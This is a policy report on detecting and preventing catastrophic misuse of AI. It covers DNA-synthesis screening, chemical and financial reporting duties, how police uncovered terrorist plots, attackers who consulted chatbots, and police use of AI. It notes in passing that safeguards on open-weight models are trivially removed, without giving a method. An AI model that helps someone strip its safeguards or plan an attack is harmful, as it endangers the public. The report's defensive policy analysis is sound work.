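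The European Commission proposed EU-wide screening rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Most of the act is about competitiveness, including simpler regulation and easier access to finance (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The screening rules fit that aim because, according to the text published by the Council of the EU, differing or absent national rules raise companies' costs as well as weakening prevention. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions* reports that health ministers held only a first debate on the regulation in June 2026. The European Parliament must also agree to it, so European suppliers ended the year without an EU-wide duty to screen.

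Whether a screening mandate is worth its cost depends mainly on how likely an attack is. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and expect a similar result in the United States. GovAI's range for the annual chance of an epidemic spans a factor of about 70, so the ratio can't be precise. The costs are easier to estimate, and Franz and colleagues note that free screening software has reduced them. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU funding and a mandate for everyone.

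### Chemicals, equipment and money

The EESC (2026), a committee that advises the EU's institutions, recommended regulating dangerous biological products like the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and licensing the people allowed to receive them. Governments have much more experience controlling chemicals than DNA. They already control the sale of some explosives ingredients and poisons, and people who sell or handle dangerous things often have a duty to report suspicious behaviour.

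| Who may notice | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of explosives ingredients | Reports are mostly voluntary | Must report suspicious purchases to the Home Office within 24 hours | Must report them to a national contact point within 24 hours |
| Banks | Must report to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, normally within 30 days | Must report to the National Crime Agency | Must report to a national financial intelligence unit |
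| Laboratories holding listed pathogens | Must report theft or loss to federal regulators immediately | Must notify the Home Office of what they hold and tell police, on request, who has access | National rules vary |
| Relatives and friends | No general duty | Must disclose information that could help prevent terrorism | National rules vary |

The European reporting rules for chemicals come from Regulation 2019/1148, which also bars private buyers from obtaining the most dangerous mixtures without a licence. Britain's Poisons Act 1972 covers poisons as well as explosives ingredients. The reporting duties depend on a shop assistant or online seller noticing something odd, such as a buyer who can't explain what a product is for. This is less systematic than having software check every order, but a person can notice nervousness or an implausible story.

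Until July 2023, the United States required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks and check staff against a terrorist watchlist. Congress let that programme lapse and had still not restored it two years later. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections of the plants that make them. These inspections are useful against industrial-scale diversion but much less useful against one person making a small quantity.

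Buying ordinary laboratory equipment is only weak evidence of a plot. Universities, start-ups, schools and hobbyists all buy it, and most sellers have no duty to report a purchase. About 40 governments coordinate export controls on more specialised items through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The controls make it harder for a foreign weapons programme to equip itself, but they don't usually apply to domestic sales.

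Banks can see that a customer paid a laboratory supplier, but rarely what the customer bought. They look mainly for fraud and money laundering, and a plot funded from someone's wages may resemble neither. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 financial year, so one report about a few modest purchases would probably get little attention. Financial records are more useful once the police have identified a suspect, because they can show the person's other purchases and who helped to pay.

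### People who notice something

Neighbours, deliveries, waste or a landlord may give away a home laboratory. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, where officials found thousands of vials, some with labels suggesting dangerous pathogens. The authorities knew in 2023 of possible links to Las Vegas, but found a second laboratory there only in January 2026, after a separate tip. Prosecutors charged the man behind the Reedley site in 2023 with offences related to selling medical tests, not with weapons offences. The case still shows how long a physical site can go unnoticed, even when investigators have a reason to look for one.

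Colleagues are better placed to recognise misuse inside a working laboratory, where the equipment and materials are expected. They may notice someone working at strange hours or using supplies that don't fit the project. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must also have the FBI check people before giving them access. These checks can find a criminal record, but someone who becomes radicalised later would already have passed.

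Relatives and friends may know about a plot before any company does. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that 64% had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. The sample probably overstates how often such people disclose their plans, because researchers can't study those who kept quiet and were never discovered. It also includes many who planned simpler attacks than those considered here. But someone who gets technical advice from an AI may still tell family or friends about a grievance, so using an AI would not automatically remove this source of warning.

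Whether people report what they know depends partly on what they expect to happen next. A mother may hesitate to call a counter-terrorism hotline if she thinks her son will go to prison for a fantasy. A supplier may fear a lawsuit or the loss of a customer. Legal protection for honest reports would help the supplier. The family may be more willing to call somebody who can offer help as well as make an arrest.

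### After a release

Disease surveillance can limit the damage from a biological attack, but it works only after the attacker has released something. Doctors report certain illnesses to health authorities, laboratories identify unusual samples, and some cities test wastewater for viruses. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency.

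Early detection matters because infections can grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, a response that starts 12 days earlier has one eighth as many infections to contain (2³ = 8). Responding earlier may also prevent an outbreak from becoming an epidemic. Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well as screening, since both would help against natural and deliberate outbreaks.

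Recognising an outbreak is easier than recognising that someone caused it deliberately. After members of the Rajneeshee commune contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella in 1984, health officials quickly identified the infection but at first blamed restaurant workers' hygiene. Investigators established the real cause about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers of crimes.

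Establishing who was responsible can take much longer. The FBI did not close its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters until 2010. The US National Research Council then reviewed the scientific evidence and concluded that it could not, on its own, definitively show where the anthrax came from. Investigators today might have a better starting point if the attacker had bought synthetic DNA from a company that kept records.

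Fast attribution could deter a government that fears retaliation, and perhaps a group that wants to survive. It would have little effect on someone who expects to die in the attack or wants credit for it.

### RAND's strategy and the NTI exercise

In the interview on open-weight models, Steph Guerra described four layers of defence that RAND's biosecurity researchers propose. Developers would strengthen safeguards and limit access to the most dangerous capabilities, while screening would stop attackers from getting materials. Governments and companies would monitor for misuse in real time. If an attack still happened, the authorities would respond and attribute it quickly. Guerra expects model safeguards to stop some lone actors but not a capable state, though early detection and attribution might deter one.

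Open-weight models put a hole in the first layer, because RAND found their safeguards trivial to remove. The other layers then have to do more. If they worked independently, the chance that at least one of them caught a plot would be:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

Here each p is the chance that one layer catches a plot. Layers that catch 40%, 30% and 20% of plots would together catch about 66%, but very high rates are hard to reach this way. In the earlier example, a tenfold rise in plotters' success meant that the share stopped had to rise from 50% to 95%. Reaching 95% would take nine layers that each catch 30% of what the others miss. Real layers are also unlikely to be independent, since a plotter careful enough to get past one may be careful about the rest.

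In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference led senior leaders through a fictional attack in which an extremist group used AI to engineer a new enterovirus. The resulting pandemic caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths in the scenario. O'Prey and Teran report in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* that technical and counter-terrorism experts found the scenario plausible and deeply concerning. The exercise's findings were that existing security arrangements were not ready for such a threat, that there were several points at which someone could intervene, and that governments lacked an official international forum for coordinating on it.

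An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows whom to call. It is poor evidence of how likely the attack is, because the organisers decided in advance that the attack would succeed. The laboratory trial that found only modest help for novices began months later. O'Prey and Teran recommend research on safeguards, national AI safety institutes, an international platform for good practice, and the use of AI in pandemic preparedness. They also warn against restrictions that would hold back useful science. Most of these measures would take years, so they would do little about a plot already under way.

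### Cyberattacks, and the time left to act

A cyberattack avoids nearly all of these chokepoints. It needs no pathogens, chemicals or laboratory, and one person with a computer can run it from another country. An attacker may rent servers or buy stolen passwords, which leaves some traces, but millions of people rent servers. The best place to detect an attack is usually inside the victim's network, where security staff may notice an intruder. They can then shut the intruder out without knowing who it is.

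The time available is also much shorter. AISI estimated that its simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and an AI agent can work through the night. An attack on a power or water system might take longer, because the attacker would have to learn how the equipment works before causing serious damage, and that would give defenders a chance to stop it. If the intruder causes damage within hours of getting in, the police will mostly be investigating a crime that has already happened.

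Time matters for physical plots too. Let L be the number of days between the first step that somebody notices and the harm. The authorities can prevent the harm only if:

reporting time + assessment time + time to find and stop the person < L

Suppose that a supplier reports an order after one day, an agency takes 14 days to assess the report, and the police need another 14 to identify the customer and get legal authority to act. The police can then act 29 days after the order. If the plotter still has 90 days of work to do, they have about two months to spare. If AI cuts the remaining work to 30 days, they have one day. If it cuts the work to 20 days, they are nine days too late, even though the supplier reported promptly. A bank that used its full 30 days to file a report would leave the police no time to act in either of the two shorter cases.

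A faster plot also gives other people fewer chances to notice it. Governments can make up some of the lost time by setting short deadlines for reports and having specialists ready to read them. NSTM-6 leaves NIST to set the deadlines for suppliers' reports, and NIST's duties depend on funding.

Police who act at the first sign have the most time to intervene but the weakest evidence. An unusual order is rarely enough to justify a search, let alone an arrest. They can ask the supplier to delay the shipment, or visit the customer and ask what the order is for, and either step may end a half-formed plan. It may also prompt a serious plotter to be more careful, so investigators sometimes watch and wait instead, which leaves them less time to stop the plot.

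## How have police caught people planning mass harm or running AI models privately?

Police have mostly caught people planning mass harm through tips or while investigating something else. People who made illegal images with AI on their own computers were usually caught because they sent the images to others. Police can use these methods without seeing what anyone types into a model, but the methods work best on people who are in contact with others.

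### What first alerts the police

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) studied 86 terrorist plots and attacks against American targets from 1999 to 2009, 68 of which were foiled. The American Prospect reports that observations by police officers or the public brought more than 80% of the foiled plots to light, while intelligence reporting supplied the first clue in 19%. Public tips, informants and undercover officers together uncovered 40%. More than one plot in five surfaced while police were investigating an apparently unrelated crime, such as a robbery. According to ExecutiveGov, some of the first clues looked too ordinary to meet the federal standard for a suspicious-activity report.

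In Torrance, California, officers investigating petrol-station robberies in 2005 searched a suspect's flat and found plans to attack military recruiting offices and synagogues. The investigation into a plot against Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began in 2006 after a shop clerk saw men training with guns in a video they had asked him to copy.

Reports from suppliers have also led to an arrest. In 2011 a chemical company in North Carolina told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and a freight company that had received the delivery called the local police. The FBI found that he had been collecting bomb ingredients and researching targets, apparently alone. A judge sentenced him to life in prison.

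Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, has started far fewer of the known cases. In 2014 the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, examined 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with jihadist terrorism since September 2001. The bulk collection of Americans' phone records helped start at most 1.8% of the cases, and the National Security Agency's surveillance of foreigners abroad helped start 4.4%. The think tank concluded that officials needed to understand and share what they already knew from ordinary police and intelligence work more than they needed more bulk data.

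A US government watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, judged surveillance of selected foreigners more favourably. It reported in 2014 that this surveillance first revealed a suspect or a plot in about 30 of the cases it had reviewed. One was Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The National Security Agency was watching an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when Zazi emailed him for urgent advice on making explosives. A plotter today could ask a model on his own computer instead, leaving no message to intercept.

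In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) found that agencies usually stop a plot after getting precise information about what a particular group is planning, most often from domestic police and security work. Analysts rarely uncover a plot by linking small clues. This is discouraging for detecting lone attackers, because they have no group for an informant to join.

All these shares come from plots that became public. They may understate the role of secret intelligence, because agencies have reasons to hide how they learned of a plot. They also count only the first clue, but intercepted messages may matter more later, when investigators are looking for others involved. Few of the plots involved biological weapons, so the figures are a rough guide to how police might discover a biological plot.

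Later projects cover more cases. *Terrorist Plots Against the United States* (Strom, Hollywood and Pope, 2016) analyses 150 completed and foiled plots from 1995 to 2012, and *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a project that covers 121 American plots and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. In its report on the American plots, START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, distinguishes foiled plots, which somebody stopped, from failed ones, in which the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds. An AI model that corrected plotters' mistakes would turn some failed plots into successful attacks unless the police foiled them first.

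*Suspicious Preoperational Activities and Law Enforcement* reports that police were more likely to stop plots that involved threats, surveillance of a target, or recruitment or fundraising. Successful plots more often involved false documents or other misrepresentation of identity. Someone working quietly at home on a biological weapon might make no threats and recruit nobody.

### Undercover sellers

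Undercover officers who pose as sellers of poisons or weapons can find plotters whom nobody has reported. In 2015 a British court sentenced Mohammed Ammer Ali, a computer programmer from Liverpool, to eight years in prison for trying to buy ricin on the dark web (a part of the internet that hides its users' locations). The seller was an FBI agent who sent him a harmless powder, and British police arrested Ali after it arrived. Ali said he had been curious, and prosecutors did not link him to any terrorist group.

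The FBI caught Cheng Le, a New Yorker, in much the same way. He ordered what he believed was ricin and asked the undercover seller about buying more to sell to his own customers. A jury convicted him in 2015, and a judge later sentenced him to 16 years.

In both cases the buyer made contact first, so the FBI did not have to search through innocent people to find him. His messages also gave prosecutors evidence of what he wanted. But this method catches only people who try to buy the weapon itself from a stranger. A plotter with good advice from an AI model might be more inclined to make the weapon, and would then buy materials from ordinary suppliers instead.

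In 2018, German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made ricin at home, and a court later sentenced him to ten years. German newspapers reported that American intelligence had noticed his online purchases and passed on a tip. Few terrorism cases start with signals intelligence, but it may have helped expose this one, which is among the few in which the plotter had produced a biological toxin.

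### Can a sting create the offender?

In a longer sting, an informant or undercover officer may spend months with a suspect, discussing a plan and supplying fake weapons. Critics say this can draw people into terrorist plots when they would otherwise only have talked. Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute reported in 2014 that nearly half of the more than 500 federal terrorism convictions since 2001 came from cases based on informants. Almost 30% of the convictions came from cases in which an informant had played an active part in the plot.

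Critics of FBI stings often cite the case of four men from Newburgh, New York, whom a jury convicted in 2010 of plotting to bomb synagogues and shoot down military aircraft. An FBI informant had offered their leader, James Cromitie, $250,000, and the FBI had supplied the fake bombs and missile. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, said Cromitie was incapable of committing an act of terrorism on his own, but an appeals court upheld the convictions. McMahon ordered the early release of the other three men in 2023 and of Cromitie in 2024.

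Under American federal law, entrapment is a defence if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not predisposed to commit it. Merely offering an opportunity does not count as inducement. Since the Supreme Court's decision in Jacobson v. United States (1992), once inducement is an issue, prosecutors have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was predisposed before government agents first approached him. English law has no entrapment defence, but since R v Looseley (2001) a judge can stop a prosecution if the police did more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit the crime.

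American officials defend stings by saying they give suspects chances to walk away. In 2010 FBI agents supplied a fake bomb to a teenager in Portland, Oregon, who then tried to set it off at a Christmas tree lighting. Eric Holder, then attorney general, said the teenager had been given several opportunities to take a different path and had chosen to continue each time. Officials also argue that a suspect left alone may find a real accomplice. They can rarely prove this in a given case, because no one can see what the suspect would have done without the sting. A suspect who continues after months of encouragement from a friend is also different from one who arrives with a plan.

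Open-weight models could strengthen the officials' side. The best reason to think Cromitie harmless was that he lacked both skill and weapons, and a model might supply the skill. In United States v. Hollingsworth (1994), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, held that predisposition depends partly on whether the defendant was in a position to commit the crime without the government's help. A capable model on the defendant's laptop would be relevant to that question.

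Figures on foiled plots also include stings in which an informant provided the plan, the money and the weapons. The share of plots exposed by informants may therefore overstate how many dangerous people informants find. AI-run personas could make this overstatement worse if they let police hold many more undercover conversations.

For catastrophic misuse, an undercover seller who waits for buyers to make contact seems more useful than a long operation around someone who has only talked. With the undercover seller, the suspect acts first, which leaves less doubt about whose idea the crime was.

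### The anthrax letters

All these methods can fail against an insider. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years.

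If the FBI was right, Ivins's job gave him everything he needed, so he did not have to order a pathogen, rent a room or ask anyone for instructions. Electronic door records showed that he spent unusually long hours in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were mailed, but a scientist working late would not have alarmed anyone. He also advised the FBI on anthrax early in the investigation.

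The FBI first focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom officials publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. Prosecutors never charged him, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement with him worth $5.8 million. Meanwhile, scientists had found rare genetic variants in the spores from the letters and compared them with more than 1,000 laboratory samples. The closest match was a flask that Ivins looked after. Other people also had access to that material, so the match narrowed the search but did not identify the sender.

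Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The FBI had taken almost seven years to reach that point. No court tested the evidence against him, so the National Research Council's later doubts about the scientific evidence remain important. Fast, reliable attribution would have been even harder if the attacker had used a widely available strain or worked outside the group of laboratories that the FBI could ask for samples.

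Checks inside the laboratory might have done more than outside monitoring. A panel of experts reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records with a court's permission and concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance. That suggests more careful vetting of the small number of people with access to dangerous pathogens. But most people with a psychiatric history will never hurt anyone, and scientists may avoid treatment if they think they will lose their jobs over it.

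### Attackers who used AI

In the best-documented attacks involving AI, police learned of the AI use afterwards. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before fireworks and fuel in the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Investigators found that he had used ChatGPT, a hosted service, to ask about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's answers contained information already available on the internet and warnings against illegal acts. Given his military training, he may not have needed the help.

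On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus died when he blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion injured four other people and badly damaged the clinic. According to federal prosecutors, Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about making powerful explosives. They did not name the program, so it is unclear whether a company hosted it. Prosecutors accused another man, Daniel Park, of sending Bartkus large amounts of an explosive ingredient and visiting him to run experiments. Park died in custody before trial. Bartkus seems to have had help from both a person and an AI program, and it is hard to know how much each contributed.

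Prosecutors have made a similar claim about a much deadlier bombing in Delhi in November 2025. CSIS cites a report that, according to the charge sheet, the main suspect used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket and what proportions to mix. If the charge sheet is right, ChatGPT was not his only source of instruction. He also had links to al-Qaeda's branch in the Indian subcontinent, which could have taught him too.

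Indian police had found part of that network through an ordinary investigation of threatening posters in Kashmir. It led them to several suspects and nearly three tonnes of bomb-making material shortly before the explosion. The network's use of a chatbot had not kept it hidden, though police did not find everyone in time.

These cases show that people preparing attacks turn to chatbots for technical help, but none shows that AI made possible an attack that would otherwise have failed. Where the service is known, it was a hosted one, so the company could in principle have noticed something, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

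Attackers seem to have rarely used self-hosted models so far. There are no well-documented cases, even though police normally search a dead attacker's computers and a large model file is fairly easy to recognise. But some attackers may have destroyed or encrypted their devices before police could search them.

### United States v. Anderegg

The closest precedent for catching someone who misuses a model in private comes from cases of child sexual abuse imagery, which offenders have made on their own machines with open image models. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, allegedly used Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures. The government says he installed it on his laptop and added components that let it produce sexual images, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

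Police found Anderegg through a report from Meta, which owns Instagram, not through the AI model. In October 2023, Meta reported that a user had sent what looked like AI-generated abuse images to a child's account. In the same conversation, the user had explained how he made the images. The report went to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police. Officers linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* puts the child's age at 15 and the number of images in the thousands.

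Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing and distributing obscene images of minors, sending them to a child under 16, and possessing them. A district judge dismissed the possession charge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision on 25 August 2026. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that the government cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. It later made an exception for images of real children, because producing them harms a child, but the government conceded that Anderegg's images did not show a real child.

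The government argued that such images can help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, support the market for real abuse images and make real victims harder to identify. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002, in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition, according to the full opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The appeals judges had misgivings because generated images have become so realistic, but the older ruling bound them. Two of the three wrote separately that guidance from the Supreme Court would be useful.

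The decision concerns only possession at home, and the other three charges remain, including the one for making the images. As far as the ruling shows, Anderegg has not been convicted of any of them, and the court took the indictment's allegations as true only for the appeal. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a blog post, predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, but no petition appears to have followed so far. Whether a government may punish people for possessing weapons instructions or AI tools is a separate legal question.

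### Operation Cumberland

In Operation Cumberland, police started with one seller and found many of his customers. The main suspect, a Dane, sold access to AI-generated abuse images through a website, where users paid a small fee for a password. Danish police led the investigation, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinated it. Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material* reports that investigators identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 people and searched 33 homes.

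Most of the people investigated were therefore customers, whom police could trace without knowing anything about the model. One suspect, in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, had paid through PayPal. Identifying him required legal orders for account and payment records, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*. The Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce's *Operation Cumberland* (2025) reports that Danish police also alerted Australian police to two alleged subscribers.

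Countries treated the customers differently. Dutch police held warning talks with four suspected buyers instead of arresting them, according to NL Times' *Dutch police help take down AI child porn ring; 25 arrested worldwide* (2025). Europol said a lack of national laws on AI-generated images had made the investigation exceptionally difficult, according to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*.

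A Danish district court judgment (Retten i Randers, 2025) appears to concern the main suspect, although its dates do not fully match Europol's. The court found that the defendant had made 36,209 illegal images with AI programs on his computer. He set up his own website after others excluded him for what he posted, and he earned at least €3,329 from subscriptions. In June 2025 an appeals court raised his sentence to 18 months in prison. His argument that no real child appeared in the images failed because Danish law covers realistic images of children who do not exist.

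A police witness said that none of the images matched any that police had recorded in earlier cases. Platforms commonly look for abuse images by comparing uploaded files with a database of known ones. This method misses new images made by a model, so platforms need to judge the content itself or rely on someone to report it.

### Would a lone attacker share anything?

Other offenders exposed themselves through their dealings with people. ABC News' *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI* reports that Hugh Nelson took commissions for abuse images in online chatrooms. Police caught him after he offered his services to an undercover officer. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska states in *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography* that Anthaney O'Connor came to police attention by reporting another man's sexual interest in children. Officers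 then discovered that O'Connor had used AI to make abuse images.

These cases show that police can catch people who run models privately, but they don't show what share of those people police catch. Someone who makes such images and never sends them to anyone is unlikely to appear in a court record. Sharing is also part of the crime for many of these offenders, because they want money, status or contact with a child. A person planning a biological attack has no similar reason to show anyone what a model has produced.

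Such a person may still tell family or friends, as most of the lone terrorists whom Gill and colleagues studied did, or alarm a supplier. Aldawsari's case is probably a better guide to catching a lone attacker than Anderegg's. Aldawsari kept his plans in a private journal, but he had to order a chemical from a company whose staff thought the order was strange.

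## What can AI add to police and intelligence work?

AI can go through tips, seized phones and video much faster than police staff can. That could help against someone who runs an open-weight model privately, because the evidence may lie in a supplier's report or on the suspect's own computer. But most published results are the agencies' own claims, and there is little independent evidence that AI has exposed a plot the police would otherwise have missed.

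In each task below, a person makes the decision that follows from the AI's output. Mistakes in that output do the most harm when the person cannot easily notice them.

| Task | Input | Output | What a person decides | How an error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting tips | Calls and online reports | Summary, category or priority score | Which tips to follow up first | A serious tip with a low score waits |
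| Searching devices | Files from phones, computers and cameras | Passages or clips worth a look | What to examine as evidence | Nobody opens the file that the search missed |
| Translating | Foreign-language text or speech | Text the officer can read | Whether to act or ask a linguist | Later summaries and searches repeat the wrong wording |
| Linking records | Databases and case reports | A profile or a network of contacts | Whom to look into | One person's history attaches to another |
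| Monitoring forums | Public posts | Posts sorted by topic or threat | Which accounts to identify | A joke enters a file as a threat |
| Running personas | A suspect's messages | Replies and a transcript | Whether to continue or arrest | The persona suggests the crime, and the transcript looks like proof of intent |
| Proposing suspects | Images, locations or past records | A ranked list of people or places | Whom to question or where to patrol | Officers build a case against the wrong person |

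### Sorting tips

The public and police officers supplied the first clue in most of the foiled American plots described earlier, so handling tips faster could be especially valuable. The FBI already uses AI to rank tips. According to the Department of Justice, the software reads the text of an online tip, or a synopsis of a call, and estimates how likely the tip is to be a useful lead.

In May 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, described newer tools that transcribe and summarise each call and compare it with other complaints, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). He said they had helped stop a massacre at a school in North Carolina, but his account doesn't show whether staff would have missed the tip without AI. He also claimed that AI had no role at the FBI when he arrived in 2025. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric,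 facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) reports that the FBI had listed 19 uses in 2024, which is a reason to treat his other claims with caution.

Outsiders can't check how accurate the scores are. The Presidential Prayer Team's *FBI Uses AI to Streamline Threat Analysis* (2024), a brief news summary, reports that the accuracy data is blacked out in the public documents.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a similar tool since May 2025. A language model writes a short English summary of each web tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a category from a fixed list, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the public inventory of AI systems kept by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Analysts then get to the tips in urgent categories sooner. A serious tip in the wrong category would wait longer, but DHS classes the tool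 as "not high-impact" and the entry gives no error rate.

Using AI to read tips faster doesn't correct poor judgement by the staff who handle them. In January 2018 a caller gave the FBI's tip line a detailed warning about Nikolas Cruz. Staff closed the case without telling the local office, and the next month Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. If an AI had rated the tip as high risk, staff might have hesitated to close the case, but a low rating would have made their mistake easier to defend.

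### Seized phones and video

London's Metropolitan Police already uses AI to search video for people, vehicles and events. In *Met to announce ambitious plans to scale drones, LFR and AI*, the force says this saved 454 officer days across 23 major cases with more than 16,000 hours of footage, or about 20 days per case. Watching 16,000 hours at normal speed would take one officer 2,000 eight-hour days, so either officers didn't watch all the footage in such cases before, or they still watch much of it.

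The British Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* gives a more dramatic example, a kidnapping case in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours. Neither figure measures what the software missed, which officers could find out only by watching the same footage and comparing results.

AI can similarly save time and money when police search phones. Bedfordshire Police is piloting Nectar, a system from the American company Palantir. 24tv.ua's *Лучше Шерлока Холмса*, a Russian-language summary of a Guardian report, describes how detectives used Nectar on about two dozen phones from a gang that stole £800,000 through cash machines. In a day, Nectar translated more than 100,000 Romanian messages, which would have taken human translators weeks or months and cost about £30,000. It also flagged about 120 possible further offences, though investigators have to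 check whatever it finds.

The Home Office seems to mean the same case when it says that AI instantly translated half a million e-books of data, "leading to the arrest" of a gang. In the fuller account, police estimated that everything on the phones, including photographs, amounted to half a million e-books. Detectives seized the phones after arresting the suspects, so AI did not find the gang, though the time saving may well be real.

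Search tools could be especially useful on the computer of a suspect who has run a model at home. Police could search it with open-weight models running on their own machines, which would keep sensitive evidence there. The FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said in August 2026 that the bureau was prioritising on-premises systems where they suited the work, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). She did not say which models the bureau used.

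### Police.AI

Police.AI is the national centre meant to test such tools and spread them across England and Wales. In January 2026 the government promised it £115 million, strict testing standards and a public register of what each force uses, according to techUK's *New national AI policing centre set to help forces benefit from technology*. It opened on 10 June with £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The two sums may cover different things.

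The centre's largest project is still a trial. During 2026–27, up to ten forces will test tools that sort and summarise digital evidence, and the Home Office plans to extend the tools to every force in 2027. It set that date before it had the trial results, so the plan makes little allowance for the possibility that the tools don't work.

The Home Office also says that Police.AI will free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers, about 2% of those in England and Wales. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) points out that this figure comes from internal estimates and that the time saved may not lead to extra patrols.

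### Translation and transcription errors

Patel says current models translate with 80% accuracy, so linguists can concentrate on the other 20%. They can do that only if someone can tell which 20% is wrong. A mistranslated sentence often reads as smoothly as a correct one, and an officer who needs the translation can't check it against the original.

In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker because Facebook's software had translated his post "good morning" as "attack them". No officer who could read Arabic had looked at the post before the arrest. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, but even in 2017 police could easily have caught the mistake by asking an Arabic speaker.

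Transcription software can invent words that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts made with OpenAI's Whisper, and in 38% of those cases the invention was harmful in some way, for example because it described violence. The tests date from 2023 and included many speakers with a language disorder, so a current system on an ordinary call should do better. Even a much lower rate would matter on a line that receives thousands of tips a week, since an invented threat could send armed officers to somebody's door. Keeping the recording with the transcript and listening to it before acting would prevent most of that harm.

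### Linking records

A strange chemical order, a bank's report and a worried sister's call may mean little until someone connects them, and police may miss the connection if the records sit in three databases under slightly different names. Dahl's study of failed plots found that analysts seldom uncovered one by joining up small clues. AI could help them do so, but only with clues that someone has reported and recorded correctly.

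British police are testing such systems. One of them, Nectar, is meant to give "a single, unified view" of data from nine forces and eventually to cover the country, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*. In another part of the project, police in the East Midlands hired Palantir to find out whether they needed such a platform, according to EMSOU's *Police pilot advanced data platform to tackle serious and organised crime* (2025). Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that a national system for sharing intelligence is also in development.

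The Metropolitan Police wanted Palantir's help too, but the mayor's office blocked a £50 million deal because it doubted the value for money, according to the BBC's *Police face cuts after mayor blocks AI tech deal*. Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion* (2026) reports that the commissioner, Mark Rowley, complains that forces' data is poorly integrated. New software can't easily make up for records that are out of date or wrong, and linking forces' records lets an error in one force's files reach the others.

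These databases also hold a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. Nectar's data includes victims' health records and details of their sex lives, according to Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled*. Victims who fear that police software will search such records may be less willing to come forward, which would deprive police of tips they depend on.

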